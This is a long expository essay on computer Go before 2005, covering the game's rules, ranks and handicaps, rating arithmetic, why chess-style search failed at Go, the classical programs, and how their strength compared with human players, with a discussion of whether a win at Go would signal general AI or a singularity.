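# Computer Go and the professionals: the gap in strength, and the game as a sign of approaching general AI

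## Go, its ranks and handicaps, and the idea of a singularity

Computer Go is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that deals with programs that play Go, a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Chess had been the field's showpiece since the 1950s, but many people lost interest in it after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Attention moved to Go, where the best programs still lost to ordinary club players. Thore Graepel, a Microsoft researcher and keen amateur player, called computer Go "one of the great AI challenges today" in a 2004 article by Ross for Microsoft Research.

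People used Go to judge how near machines had come to human intelligence partly because it was convenient. The game has short rules, no dice and no hidden information, and its players already rank one another on a fine scale, so anyone can tell how good a program is by seeing whom it beats. The other reason was a guess about what strong play requires. Go players explain their moves by judgement and intuition more than by calculation, and many people concluded that a program able to beat a top professional would have to think somewhat as people do. They treated such a win as a marker, meaning an achievement that counts as evidence that general AI, or even a "singularity", is nearer. Testing that inference requires a way to measure the gap between programs and professionals, and careful definitions of "general AI" and "singularity".

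### How the game works

A full Go board has 19 by 19 lines, which meet at 361 intersections. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone of their colour on an empty intersection, and Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, though the opponent can capture them. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. Learners and people who want a quick game can use smaller boards, and the British Go Association's *How to Play* advises beginners to start on 9×9, which has 81 intersections.

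Capture depends on liberties, the empty points directly next to a stone along the lines. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals don't count) form a string and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's string takes the whole string off the board and keeps the stones as prisoners. Players may not fill the last liberty of their own string unless the same move captures enemy stones.

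This ban on self-capture makes a group permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. White would have to fill both eyes to capture a black group, but a white stone in either eye would have no liberties while the other stays open, so White can never legally make the first of the two moves. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board, and a single move at the right point can decide whether a group lives or dies. The exception is seki, a standoff in which two opposing groups both lack two eyes and neither player can attack first without losing their own group. Another rule, ko, stops the players from capturing and recapturing the same single stone forever. After the first capture, the other player has to move elsewhere before taking back.

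The game ends when both players pass. They agree on which stones are dead, remove them as prisoners, and score one point for each empty intersection in their territory and one for each prisoner. In the British Go Association's sample game on a 9×9 board, Black has 15 points of territory and one prisoner, White has 17 points and no prisoners, and White wins by 17 to 16. The American Go Association's *AGA Concise Rules of Go* (1991) also allow players to count their living stones and territory and ignore the prisoners, with some bookkeeping that makes both methods produce the same winner.

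Moving first is an advantage worth about 7 points, so in games between equals White receives compensation, called komi. The American rules set komi at 7½ points, and the half point prevents draws.

### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur ranks start at about 30 kyu for a beginner and count down to 1 kyu, then count up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. There is no rank of zero, so 1 dan comes directly after 1 kyu. Licensed professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, and all of them are stronger than nearly all amateurs. (A "3 dan" without further description is an amateur.)

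Handicaps make differences in rank measurable. The weaker player takes Black and places two to nine stones on the board before White's first move, roughly one for each rank of difference. If the ranks are right, both players then have about an even chance of winning. A player who is "six stones weaker" than another therefore needs a six-stone head start to win half the games.

A 5 kyu player is seven ranks below a 3 dan and so receives a handicap of seven stones. Four of those ranks lead up to 1 kyu, one more to 1 dan and two more to 3 dan. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* puts the same ranks on a numerical scale with 100 points per grade, where 5 kyu is 1600 and 3 dan is 2300.

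Seven stones is slightly too few. In the smallest handicap, called one stone, Black gets no extra stone but moves first as usual and gives White no komi, or only half a point. That is worth the 7 points of komi, or about half a stone if a stone is worth 14 points. Each further stone offsets a full rank, so a handicap of H stones offsets H − ½ ranks. The federation's formula therefore subtracts 100 × (H − 0.5) points from the rating difference, and seven stones cancel 650 of the 700 points in the example.

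Professional grades are closer together in strength than amateur ranks. The federation provisionally rates a 1 dan professional at 2700, equal to a 7 dan amateur, and adds only 30 points for each further grade, so a 9 dan professional is rated 2940. All nine grades fit into less than two and a half amateur ranks because professional organisations award them largely for tournament achievement, without tying each to a handicap stone. The scale also stops at 9 dan, so the best players in the world hold the same grade as noticeably weaker colleagues.

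| Rank | European rating | Stones below a 9 dan professional | Chance of beating a player rated 100 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 100 | 28.4 | 38% |
| 5 kyu | 1600 | 13.4 | 31% |
| 1 dan | 2100 | 8.4 | 27% |
| 3 dan | 2300 | 6.4 | 25% |
| 7 dan amateur, 1 dan professional | 2700 | 2.4 | 19% |
| 9 dan professional | 2940 | 0 | 19% |

The third column is the rating difference divided by 100. Its large values are extrapolations, since handicaps usually stop at nine stones. With many more than nine, the weaker player may not understand the purpose of White's moves, and the game is no longer much of a test. Ranks also differ between countries, so a 2 kyu in one may be a 5 kyu in another. An error of a stone or two is normal in any comparison based on rank alone. Results on the 9×9 board need even more care, because the game is so short that one extra stone offsets about six ranks.

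### From ratings to the chance of winning

An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, expresses strength as a number from which one can compute the chance of winning. In its common form, a player rated D points below the opponent wins with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

For D = 191, the power of ten is 3, so the weaker player wins one game in four. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player wins one game in eleven.

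The European system has the same shape with an adjustable scale:

E = 1 / (1 + e^(D/a)),

where a shrinks from 200 for beginners to 70 for the strongest players. (The full version subtracts a small correction that hardly affects a single game.) At a rating of 1600, a is 125. Our 5 kyu, playing the 3 dan with no handicap, faces D = 700, so e^(700/125) is about 270 and the chance of winning is about 0.4%. With seven stones the formula treats the 5 kyu as a player of 2250, for whom a is 92.5. The remaining difference is 50 points and the chance rises to about 37%. An eighth stone would lift it to about 64%. The fair handicap lies between the two, as the half-stone argument implies. These figures use the formula in force before April 2021. The federation then changed the curve and extended the scale down to 30 kyu, but it largely kept the treatment of handicaps, according to the forum contributors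 jlt and gennan, in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*.

The parameter a changes because strong players are more consistent. A 20 kyu beats someone one grade stronger in 38% of games, whereas a 7 dan does so in only 19%. One stone is therefore worth more Elo points among strong players than among weak ones, but there is no settled figure for how many. The estimates collected in *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) range from about 50 points per stone, on a server whose typical player is a middling amateur, to about 300 among professionals. Labelle admits that the professional figure is a bold extrapolation from komi statistics. The American Go Association's ratings imply a constant of about 270 points per stone, which Labelle considers clearly too high for weak players.

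This matters when converting a program's Elo rating into handicap stones. Using two published figures, a lead of 690 points is worth three stones at 230 points a stone, but four and a half at 153. Actual handicap games are better evidence where they exist. Labelle also cites a traditional guess that perfect play would be about three ranks above the top professionals.

### General AI, the intelligence explosion and the singularity

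General AI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at human level. Narrow AI does only one task or a few, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) give the leading chess programs as an example. A narrow program can be far better than any person at its task and useless for everything else. A program that only plays Go is therefore narrow however well it plays, and its beating a professional could at most be a sign that general AI is approaching.

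The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who also expected Go to be harder to program than chess. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

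The argument needs a machine that is good at designing machines. Superhuman skill at anything else, Go included, doesn't start the loop.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over driving progress and the old models of human affairs stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching singularity in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Besides AI, Vinge listed three other routes to such intelligence: large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before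 2005 or after 2030. He expected symptoms along the way, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and the ever faster spread of ideas, but thought the event itself would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) gave the word "singularity" a different meaning. He used it for a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributed this to exponential growth across many technologies, with the rate of fundamental innovation doubling every decade. His account includes machines that improve their own designs, but it culminates in people merging with their technology, whereas Vinge feared that people might lose control or die out. Kurzweil also insisted that growth would stay mathematically finite, though it would look like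 a rupture to unenhanced humans. He thought people could still say meaningful things about life after the singularity, while Vinge stressed how little anyone could know about it.

A claim that some achievement brings "the singularity" closer can mean different things. On Kurzweil's account, almost any advance that keeps up with the exponential trend counts a little, and a win at Go would be one more point on the curve. On Good's account, the win matters only if the methods behind it also help a machine do research and engineering, which is a much harder condition to meet. A win at Go is strong evidence of approaching general AI only if it would have been unlikely without methods that work far beyond Go, and the score of a match doesn't show whether that is true.

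Good had such doubts about games early on. Good (1962) reasoned that the hard part of building a mind probably came long before anything distinctively human, since humans had taken up only the last million years of evolution. If engineers could match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he argued, they could probably match that of a baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for only a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Matching the lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts", was perhaps the main problem.

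## Why the methods that won at chess failed at Go, 1968 to 2005

The record up to 2005 suggests that Go programs lost mainly because they lacked some equivalent of a player's ability to look at an unfinished position and tell who is ahead. Popular accounts usually blamed the number of moves to search instead. The cause matters for how much a win at Go would reveal about general AI. If search were the only obstacle, faster computers would eventually overcome it, and a win would mainly be evidence of faster computers. A win that required a player's judgement would mean more, though the judgement that programs lacked was a fairly specific skill.

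### Look-ahead search and Deep Blue

A classical chess program picks a move by trying out each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on. These continuations form the game tree, and the average number of legal moves at each step is its branching factor. No computer can follow every branch to checkmate, so the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without playing the game out. It then works backwards from those scores, assuming that it will always choose the branch with the best score for itself and that the opponent will always choose the worst for the program.

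In chess, a usable evaluation function is easy to write. It can add up a player's pieces, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen, and subtract the opponent's total. Programmers add refinements, such as bonuses for well-placed pieces, but material alone is a decent guide to who is winning.

Alpha-beta search chooses the same move as a full search to the same depth, but skips branches that cannot change the choice. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it one point ahead against the best replies. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it examines wins a knight for the opponent and leaves the program three points behind. The opponent may have even better replies to B, but the program can skip them because B is already worse than A.

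To show that a move is good, a program must check every reply, but it needs only one adequate answer to each. Ideal alpha-beta search therefore considers every move only at alternate levels. With branching factor b and depth d, it examines roughly b^(d/2) final positions instead of the b^d in a full search, so it can look twice as far ahead with the same effort. This requires trying the best moves first. They aren't known in advance, but simple ordering rules, such as trying captures first, work well in chess.

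Deep Blue used this method on very fast, specially built hardware. It examined about 200 million positions a second and won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, a survey by two French researchers who wrote Go programs themselves, put the speed at about a billion, but the higher figure would add less than one move to any of the depths calculated below. Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, already had a grandmaster's rating at about 500,000 positions a second. Experiments in chess had shown that deeper search went with stronger play, so IBM's engineers could buy strength with speed. The same recipe worked for checkers and Othello, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*

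### The size of the tree

A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn on average, and a game lasts about 80 turns, which gives about 35^80, or 10^123, possible continuations. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, which gives about 250^150, or 10^360. Victor Allis's thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994), made influential estimates of this kind. Bouzy and Cazenave give 10^400 for Go, which at 250 moves per turn would correspond to a game of about 167 turns.

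No machine can search all 10^123 continuations in chess either, and Deep Blue won without coming anywhere near the end of the tree. Comparing how far ahead the same machine could have looked in each game is therefore more useful than comparing the sizes of the full game trees.

At 200 million positions a second, three minutes allow N = 3.6 × 10^10 positions. Setting b^(d/2) equal to N gives

d = 2 log N / log b.

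This is 2 × 10.56 / 1.54, or about 14 moves, for chess and 2 × 10.56 / 2.40, or about 9 moves, for Go.

| Game | Legal moves per turn | Size of game tree | Moves ahead at Deep Blue's speed | Best programs in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 | 10^123 | 13.7 | At least equal to the best humans |
| Go, 9×9 | about 50 | 10^85 | 12.4 | Far weaker |
| Go, 19×19 | 250 | 10^360 | 8.8 | Far weaker |

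The depths are idealised, because Deep Blue pruned imperfectly and followed some forcing lines much further than others. The depths also hold only if a machine could score a Go position as fast as Deep Blue scored a chess position.

Looking five fewer moves ahead is a serious handicap. Looking 14 moves ahead in Go would require examining 250^7, or about 6 × 10^16, positions per turn. That is 1.7 million times as many as Deep Blue could examine, so computers would have had to double in speed about 21 times to search that far.

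By the same formula, Deep Thought searched about ten moves ahead at chess and played at grandmaster level. A Go machine with Deep Blue's speed and an equally good evaluation function would have searched nearly as far, about nine moves. Searching nine moves ahead helps somewhat less in Go, because games are longer and fights take more moves to resolve. Even so, a shortfall of one or two moves seems too small to explain why Go programs were so far below grandmaster standard that they lost to ordinary club players.

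The 9×9 board is a better test of whether tree size explains the programs' weakness, because it keeps the rules and shrinks the tree. By Bouzy and Cazenave's figures, 9×9 Go has a much smaller tree than chess, yet the best programs were still far weaker than the best human players. They put the tree for go-moku, or five-in-a-row, on a 15×15 board at about 10^80, close to that of 9×9 Go, and Allis and his colleagues had solved go-moku. So tree size poorly predicts which games computers played well.

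Bouzy and Cazenave argue that 9×9 Go was difficult for programs because of the evaluation function, not because hardly anyone had worked on it, but they do little to prove it. They admit that 9×9 competitions were too rare to show which program was best. Their survey also reports a result that supports them better. A very simple program with hardly any Go knowledge had beaten much more complex classical programs on the 9×9 board by scoring positions with playouts (fast, partly random continuations to the end of the game). It had the same tree to deal with and differed from the classical programs mainly in how it scored positions.

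### Why a Go position is hard to score

A chess queen is worth about nine points almost anywhere on the board. Go stones are all identical, and a stone's worth depends on what surrounds it. It may be part of a wall that secures 30 points of territory, or it may have no way to avoid capture.

A simple way to score a Go position is to count Black's stones and the empty points with only black neighbours, do the same for White, and subtract. Bouzy and Cazenave note that this rule is quick to compute but reliable only once the players have filled nearly the whole board. People stop long before that, when both can see who owns what. On the 9×9 board they stop after about 60 moves, whereas a program that relies on the rule has to continue to about move 160. On the full board the figures are about 250 and 720. A search 12 moves deep on the small board almost never reaches a position that the rule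 can score reliably.

To score a position before the game is played out, a program has to work out which groups are dead. If a 20-point corner belongs to White because the black group in it is dead, but the program gives the corner to Black, its score is off by 40 points, far more than the margin of most close games.

A program may have to read far ahead to decide whether a stone is dead, even in a ladder, one of the first tactics beginners learn. In the diagram, X marks Black's stones and O marks White's. Odd numbers are Black's moves and even numbers are White's. Columns are numbered from the left edge and rows from the bottom.

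```
row 7   .  .  .  .  .  .
row 6   .  .  5  8  .  .
row 5   .  1  4  6  7  .
row 4   X  O  2  3  .  .
row 3   .  X  X  .  .  .
column  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

The white stone starts with two liberties. Black's move 1 takes one of them and threatens to capture, so White extends with move 2 and has two liberties again. Black takes one with move 3, White extends with move 4, and the stones form a staircase across the board. Black must choose the correct side each time. If Black played move 3 on the point marked 4, White would extend to the right, have three liberties and escape.

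On an otherwise empty 19×19 board, the staircase runs into the opposite corner and Black captures 30 stones with move 59. But if White already has a stone twelve lines away at column 16, row 16, a very common opening point, White's chain connects to it on move 46 and escapes. Black is left with a trail of weak stones that White can cut apart.

A full-board alpha-beta search would have to examine about 10^71 positions to follow a 59-move ladder to its end. If the search stops after nine moves, White is still running, and the program has to estimate the outcome with its evaluation function. Even on a 9×9 board the same ladder takes 19 moves. A beginner can read it in seconds because each step has only one sensible move.

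Programmers therefore wrote separate routines for ladders. Goliath, a leading program around 1990, analysed the position once and then jumped to the far end of the ladder, which saved time in 80% of the ladders it calculated. Ladders on a normal board are relatively easy to calculate because nearly every move is forced. But Marcel Crasmaru and John Tromp proved in *Ladders are PSPACE-complete* (listed in the *Computer Go Bibliography*) that ladders become extremely hard on boards of unlimited size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a polynomial of the problem's size.

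GoTools, a program by Thomas Wolf that specialized in life-and-death problems, solved some that were hard for 5 dan amateurs and found an error in a dictionary of such problems. But it worked only if the group was completely enclosed, with no more than 13 empty points inside. Groups in real games usually have gaps in the wall around them, friendly stones nearby or a weak enemy group next door, any of which gives them more ways to live. Bouzy and Cazenave call the failure to solve problems involving such open groups the major obstacle to computer Go.

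A Go program thus had to search in order to evaluate a position, whereas a chess program evaluates the positions its search reaches. Before a Go program could add up the score, it had to run separate small searches to find out, for example, whether two strings could connect or whether a group could make an eye. It had to run each search at least twice, once with each player moving first.

All this made evaluation too slow for deep search. If one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, a program can do 18,000 in three minutes, enough to look three or four moves ahead on the full board and five on the small one. So the number of possible moves did matter, but largely because each position took so long to evaluate.

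Local answers can also be wrong for the board as a whole. *Counting the Score*, Müller's account of his program Explorer, gives an example with two white corners. Each is safe if White answers Black's moves there, but a single black move threatens both, and White can save only one. Ko fights cause similar trouble. To win a ko, a player may have to let the opponent move twice in a row somewhere else, and many positions that are safe under alternating play are lost when that happens.

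The best local move can also depend on the score elsewhere on the board. In another of Müller's examples, Black can either attack a white group at some risk or defend and let it live. Defending wins safely if Black is ahead on the rest of the board, but attacking is the only chance if Black is behind. A program that chooses moves to maximise its expected score will get one of these cases wrong, whatever value it assigns to the attack. It needs to estimate the probability of winning instead, which Müller listed among the ideas that Explorer still lacked.

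Computers did very well where local fights were independent. Late in the game, safe stones divide the board into small areas, and a program can search each one to the end. Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe used combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that split into separate parts, to find endgame play one point better than that of professionals. The positions were composed to suit the theory. Earlier in a game, the areas affect one another, so the method does not apply.

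### How the classical programs worked

Since nobody could search the whole board deeply, programmers tried to write down what good players know. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* says that Albert Zobrist's program of 1968 was probably the first Go program and could just beat a beginner. Bouzy and Cazenave trace the field back to a program by D. Lefkovitz in 1960, but say that Zobrist's was the first to beat a person.

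Zobrist's program used an influence map. Each stone radiates a value that fades with distance, positive for Black and negative for White, and the sum at each point is a rough guide to who controls it. Later programs used different rates of fading, such as 1/distance in The Many Faces of Go and 1/2^distance in Go Intellect. At a point two steps from a black stone and three from a white one, the first formula gives 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17 in Black's favour, and the second gives 1/4 − 1/8, or about 0.13. The map is quick to compute and often looks sensible, but by itself it does not show whether a stone is alive or dead, since both kinds radiate equally.

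In the 1970s Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox designed their program to analyze groups instead of single stones. Wilcox divided the board into zones with sector lines, and the program identified which groups were weak and where they could escape. Bouzy and Cazenave describe it as the first program to play better than an absolute beginner.

The next advance was the heavy use of patterns. A pattern is a small arrangement of stones and empty points, together with a suggested move and often conditions such as "this string has more than two liberties". Goliath stored patterns of 5×5 points in a compact form that a processor could compare with the board in a few fast operations.

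By the 1990s most strong programs combined all of these elements. David Fotland's commercial program The Many Faces of Go won American computer championships in 1988, 1991 and 1992. *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) describes it as a mixture of alpha-beta search, hand-written rules and pattern matching. Its searches mostly had narrow goals, such as capturing a string or making an eye. A narrow goal keeps the search tree small and lets the program use a simple test of whether the goal has been reached instead of an evaluation function.

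Programmers disagreed about how much to search beyond that. Chen Zhixing's Handtalk dominated computer tournaments from 1993 to 1997. It considered only about four candidate moves on the whole board and did very little search, because Chen thought many other things mattered more. Michael Reiss's Go4++ tried about 40 moves, estimated the score after each and played the best. Go Intellect had about 20 move generators, each with its own purpose, and a coordinator that weighted their suggestions. If one move was clearly best, the program played it at once. Otherwise it searched further with the few best candidates. GNU Go, a free program, relied on patterns and fast local searches and remained competitive until 2008.

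These programs did improve. *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000* compares games from successive tournaments. Much of the 1988 game is simple sequences that settle boundaries. The 1994 game is full of fighting over weak groups. It was a rare loss for Handtalk against The Many Faces of Go, caused by two misjudgements about groups.

### Why more knowledge helped less and less

Adding rules brought quick gains at first, then smaller and smaller ones. Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004) considered it established that knowledge-based Go programs were very difficult to improve, and gave this as a reason to try another approach. They observed that a hand-written move generator usually suggests a good move in almost no computing time, but does not check it and always contains gaps and errors.

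Those errors matter because a few bad moves can undo a whole game of good ones. A program that blunders on 2% of its moves will avoid blundering in about 8% of games in which it makes 125 moves. Müller (2001), in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, analysed a program's loss despite a huge handicap in its favour and found most of its moves quite reasonable, with just enough mistakes to lose. The program also fought a much stronger opponent on even terms when it could have played safely and kept part of its lead. A new rule removes one kind of mistake. Programmers deal with the most common kinds first, so each later rule removes fewer mistakes, while a strong opponent needs to find only one remaining weakness.

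New rules could also conflict with old ones. A program with 1,000 patterns has about 500,000 pairs of patterns that might suggest conflicting moves, and programmers had to set priorities to decide between them. A change that improved play in one position could easily make it worse in another. The only good way to notice this was to play many games, and Müller listed methods for measuring the quality of an evaluation function among the field's open problems.

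Some Go knowledge was hard to write down. Many good moves make "good shape" or remove a weakness that the opponent hasn't yet attacked. They add little territory, and a simple count may even show a loss. Müller found that a program that judged positions purely by territory played greedily and overextended. Programmers often compensated by giving these moves bonuses, which added more rules with weights to adjust.

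Chess programs had faults too, but faster computers let them search deeper and reject many bad moves before playing them. Classical Go programs gained almost nothing from faster hardware, because their mistaken rules gave the same wrong answers however fast they ran.

### Money, effort and other explanations

Chess received more attention than Go. Claude Shannon proposed it as a problem for computers in 1950, and IBM later built a machine to play it. The first scientific paper on computer Go appeared in 1963, and the main international competition, the Ing Cup, ran only from 1987 to 2000. Many of the best Go programs were commercial products whose developers kept their methods secret, so others had to rediscover them.

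Money alone does not convincingly explain Go's resistance, however. Othello received nothing like IBM's investment, yet Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in August 1997. A small university group built Chinook, which became world champion at checkers. Modest efforts were enough in both games because the methods that won at chess worked there too. By the 1990s computer Go tournaments were drawing up to 40 participants, and Müller's survey *Computer Go* (2002) ranked the game among the biggest challenges for game programmers. Classical Go programs could hardly have used the extra speed that a machine like Deep Blue would have provided.

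Complexity theory doesn't separate the games either. Bouzy and Cazenave suggest that Go may be harder than chess because Go had been proved "polynomial-space hard" and chess had not. But their survey also cites proofs that both games, on boards of any size, require exponential time in the worst case. Those proofs place the games in the same class of difficulty, which already includes every problem solvable in polynomial space. Such theorems also describe how difficulty grows with the board, so they reveal little about a board of fixed size.

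Part of the gap probably arose because people are well suited to Go. They are good at seeing shapes and at following a forced sequence like a ladder, and both skills help in Go. A program of a given absolute quality therefore looks worse at Go than at a game that suits people less.

A better idea plausibly took so long because too little effort went into finding one. In *Monte Carlo Go* (1993), Bernd Brügmann proposed scoring Go positions with random games. Programmers took another thirteen years to combine such playouts with a growing search tree and begin to catch up with strong amateurs. The idea needed no special hardware to test, and a larger field might well have got there sooner.

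## How strong Go programs were around 2005

The best Go programs of 2005 probably played at about 10 kyu on the full board, some 18 stones below a top professional, though the true gap could easily have been four stones smaller or larger. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, considered early data on program strength poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The surviving evidence is mostly handicap games, reviews and rough estimates. Taken literally, it puts programs of similar quality anywhere from 1 kyu to below 23 kyu.

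### The Ing Prize

The longest series of comparable games was played for a prize offered by the foundation of Ing Chang-Ki, a Taiwanese industrialist. The foundation held a yearly tournament for Go programs, and the winner could play for extra money against three strong young players. These were usually amateurs of 5 or 6 dan, about 12 years old, and some were training to become professionals.

There were fourteen prizes, one for each step down in handicap. The first was 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for winning two games out of three with a 17-stone handicap. The last was 40 million Taiwanese dollars (about US$1.6 million, according to Fotland's website, Smart Games) for beating a top professional in a best-of-seven match without handicap. Once a program had won a prize, the next challenger had to play for the following one.

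Nick Wedd lists the results of human–computer games at computer-go.info. In 1991 the program Goliath lost all three games with a 15-stone handicap but won all three with 17 stones. Go Intellect lost all three with 15 stones in 1994. In 1995 Handtalk won two out of three with 15 stones and then two out of three with 13, against opponents aged nine and ten. With 11 stones, it lost every game in 1996 but won two out of three in 1997.

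No program won another prize. The next handicap was nine stones, and Many Faces, Go4++ and Wulu lost all nine games they played at that handicap between 1998 and 2000. Ing had died in 1997, and the offer expired at the end of 2000. No program had come close to professional or even strong amateur level by then, according to van der Werf's doctoral thesis, *AI techniques for the game of Go* (2004), defended in January 2005.

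The smaller prizes are better evidence of how strong programs were, because each handicap corresponds to a rank, while the unclaimed million-dollar prize shows only that nobody could win it. With the first stone counted as half, an 11-stone handicap against a 6 dan makes a fair game for a player halfway between 5 and 6 kyu. The 1997 result suggests that Handtalk was at roughly this level, but the match was only three games. A program with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about 26% of the time.

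### Other games against rated players

The same conversion works for games outside the Ing events. In the table, a loss suggests the program was weaker than the rank in the last column, and a win suggests it was at least that strong. The trainee professionals count as 6 dan amateurs.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Stones | Program's result | Rank at which the game would be fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
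| 1994 | Go Intellect | Three top youth players, about 6 dan | 15 | Lost 3 of 3 | 9½ kyu |
| 1997 | Handtalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 | Won 2 of 3 | 5½ kyu |
| 1998 | Handtalk | Jean-loup Gailly, 5 kyu | 17 | Lost | 21½ kyu |
| 1998 | Many Faces | Martin Müller, 6 dan | 29 | Lost by 6 points | 23½ kyu |
| 1998–2000 | Many Faces, Go4++, Wulu | Trainee professionals | 9 | Lost 9 of 9 | 3½ kyu |
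| 2000 | Go4++ | Liao Xingwen, 4 dan | 9 | Lost by 7 points | 5½ kyu |
| 2001 | Many Faces | Korean trainee professional | 15 | Won | 9½ kyu |
| 2003 | Go++ | Jean-loup Gailly, 5 kyu | 9 | Won | 13½ kyu |
| 2005 | Many Faces | Japanese 1 kyu, aged 13 | 0 | Won by 3½ points | 1 kyu |

In 2003 Go++ beat Gailly, an ordinary club player, with a nine-stone handicap, though Wedd warns that the game may have taken place earlier. By itself the win shows only that the program was probably no weaker than 13 or 14 kyu. But Gailly was unusually difficult for a program to beat, and in February 1998 he had given Go++ 20 stones and won. Between the two games, either the program had improved a great deal or its programmer, Michael Reiss, had removed the particular faults that Gailly exploited.

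In 2000, six-year-old Liao Xingwen played Go4++ in London. The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* says the program's odd moves surprised him at first, and he suspected traps. Once he realised they were just bad moves, he grew more confident and won the even game by 54½ points. He then gave the program a nine-stone handicap and won by only seven points, worth about half a stone. That result would put Go4++ near 6 kyu. The association suggested 8 kyu, and warned that people quickly get better at beating a program as they learn its mistakes.

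### How Many Faces lost with 29 stones

Müller played his game against Many Faces in August 1998 at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe. He had just beaten every level of Fotland's 9×9 program, and the conversation turned to enormous handicaps on the full board. Fotland remembers betting a few dollars on the result, while Müller remembers an experiment that other people bet on. Everyone thought it would be hard, so they agreed to give Müller three tries, but he won on the first.

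Black already had 29 stones on the board, so Müller, playing White, could not win by collecting small gains and had to kill large groups. He planned to isolate groups and then kill them, while trying on every move to avoid losing immediately.

White began by scattering stones around the board to look for weaknesses, and Müller says that Black defended well at this stage. Black's trouble started in the bottom left corner, where White began a confused ko fight that lasted until about move 57. White came out with one safe group and used it as a base for further attacks. By move 85, the black group in the corner had only one eye.

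Many Faces then made the position worse. It spent too many moves on a failed attempt to save the group and on a counterattack against loose white stones in the centre. At other times it played elsewhere when it needed to answer, and let White break through its positions.

With move 207, White cut off another black group, in the lower right corner. The group seemed to have two safe areas for eyes, but the program missed that they depended on each other, and White killed the group soon afterwards. This second large capture made the game close. White overtook Black in the endgame and won by six points after 279 moves.

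Müller said he had been lucky and had not practised such games. But he was a Go programmer as well as a 6 dan, so he knew better than most players how a program might misjudge a position. Many Faces was not a weak program for its time, since it won the Ing tournament a few months later. The professional Janice Kim had won a similar game in July 1997, giving Handtalk 25 stones.

The mathematician Ingo Althöfer later offered €1,000 for the first program to repeat Müller's feat by giving the 1998 version of Many Faces 29 stones and winning three out of five games. Nobody had claimed the money when the offer closed at the end of 2020, according to his *handicap 29 prize*. Few programmers may have tried. Giving 29 stones also takes a particular skill at provoking mistakes, which even a program that plays very well in normal games can lack.

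### Why the estimates disagree

Familiarity with a program probably made the largest difference. Classical programs tended to repeat their mistakes, so a patient opponent could find a blunder and then steer later games towards it. Gailly studied Handtalk over many games. According to the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Game Records*, he won easily giving it 12 stones and by six points giving it 13. By July 1998 he could give it 17. Trainee professionals far stronger than Gailly had lost to Handtalk the year before when they gave it 11 stones. Handtalk was around 5½ kyu judging by their results but below 21½ kyu judging by his, a difference of 16 ranks. Some of the difference may be because Gailly had the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament one. Wedd thinks Gailly's practice mattered more, and estimates that familiarity with a program can be worth nine stones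 or more.

Both numbers are reasonable, but they measure different things. A first game measures how a program does against someone who treats it like a human opponent. Over many games, the result depends increasingly on the program's worst faults. The first-game number is the fairer one to compare with human ranks when judging the gap between programs and professionals, since people also have faults that a regular opponent could exploit. However, a professional with money at stake would certainly have practised against the program.

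Advertised ranks were often too high. Handtalk came with a Japanese 4 kyu diploma. Matthew Macfadyen, one of Britain's strongest players, gave it nine stones and won by 241 points, according to his January 1997 review, which the forum contributor And reproduces in *useful or interesting facts*. Macfadyen said he could normally give a real 4 kyu nine stones and about 100 points. Handtalk therefore did about 141 points worse than a 4 kyu would have, which at 14 points a stone makes it ten ranks weaker, or 14 kyu. Margins in such one-sided games are a crude measure of strength, because a single dead group can account for most of the difference. Michael Redmond, a professional who was then 8 dan, gave Many Faces nine stones and won by 367 points, a margin that includes prisoners and exceeds the number of intersections on the board.

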